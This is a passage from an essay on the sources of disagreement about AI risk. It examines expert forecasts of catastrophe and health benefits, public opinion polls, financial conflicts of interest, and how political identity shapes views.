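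The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

In the next survey, the experts predicted that rapid AI progress would raise American life expectancy in 2100 to 95 years, compared with 85 if progress was slow. They also expected rapid progress to prevent about 1.1 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. But they thought people around the world would be barely more satisfied with their lives (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

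An accelerationist and someone with a safety-first position could accept all these forecasts and still disagree. The accelerationist might think ten more years of life are worth an extra eight percentage points of risk, while the other might refuse to risk a catastrophe for them. In the calculations about timing, counting future generations was enough to reverse the advice. The forecasts will also appeal more to someone who values growth for its own sake than to someone who mainly wants people to be satisfied with their lives.

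Differing predictions seem to explain most of the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, but much less of the disagreement about what to do. It is hard to say how much less, because researchers have studied experts' probability estimates far more than their values. For instance, Andrew Critch's figures for how many AI professionals would accept human extinction are only guesses.

### What the public thinks

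In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll of American adults, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The second result doesn't mean that 73% expect AI to threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. "Too fast" is also ambiguous, because people may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or extinction, and the question doesn't mention what slowing down would cost. A poll that asked whether people would accept later cures in return for lower risk might get a different answer. (De Garis's votes had a similar problem, since his question didn't say how large the risk was.)

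People can also be more pessimistic about AI while thinking a disaster less likely. In the institute's panel, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Yet only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). The public may be thinking of everyday harms, since 39% expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions. They may also trust the companies less than experts do, but the survey results don't show whether that's true.

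Expert surveys can mislead in the same way. The panellists are asked when most of them will *agree* that AGI exists, so they have to predict other people's opinions as well as technology. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an early report that had presented answers to this kind of question as ordinary probabilities.

### Financial interests

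Each side accuses the other of arguing for money. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that critics focused on present harms also accuse alignment researchers of conflicts of interest, including among political advisers who try to shape laws.

Funders of research on the disagreement also have a view. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 debates between sceptics and worriers, and recommended a $1,071,000 grant for the expert panel as part of its work on risks from advanced AI (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). This is a reason to check how the researchers chose participants and worded questions. But it's hard to see how the funding could have produced the results of the 2023 debates, since a funder hoping to spread alarm would hardly have wanted the sceptics to end at 0.12%.

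Field's survey gives some evidence about how much employers influence people's views on AI risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). Safety researchers agreed much less (1.57). If industry salaries were the main reason for scepticism, the gap between industry and academia would probably be bigger. But the sample included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and people often choose a job because of what they already believe.

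Even a strong financial motive wouldn't refute anyone's argument. An investor may say that AI will cure cancer because saying so raises the value of her shares, but whether AI can cure cancer depends on biology and computers. Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word for something, such as a company's account of its own safety tests, and much less when anyone can examine the reasoning.

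### Political identity

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts human survival first and wants international control. Andreessen puts growth first and trusts markets and entrepreneurs. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, puts justice first and wants affected communities to have more power. Each manifesto combines a prediction about AI with a view of who should hold power. One text can't represent a whole movement, but the comparison helps explain why someone who distrusts government may resist evidence of a danger that seems to require more government.

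Bristow and colleagues warn about sorting, political scientists' term for people's opinions on many separate questions lining up with the group they belong to. Sorting makes opponents easier to caricature and leaves fewer people whose views cross the divide. Opinion on AI isn't fully sorted by party in the United States, since Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the call to ban superintelligence. But the money that AI companies and their critics now spend on elections could change that.

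Political identity, like money, doesn't refute an argument, because people can pick up true beliefs from their friends. In the 2023 debates, one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether others in their group did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would assume their peers had seen important new evidence. That assumption is often sensible, but a group can stay wrong for a long time if everyone waits for their friends to change their minds first.
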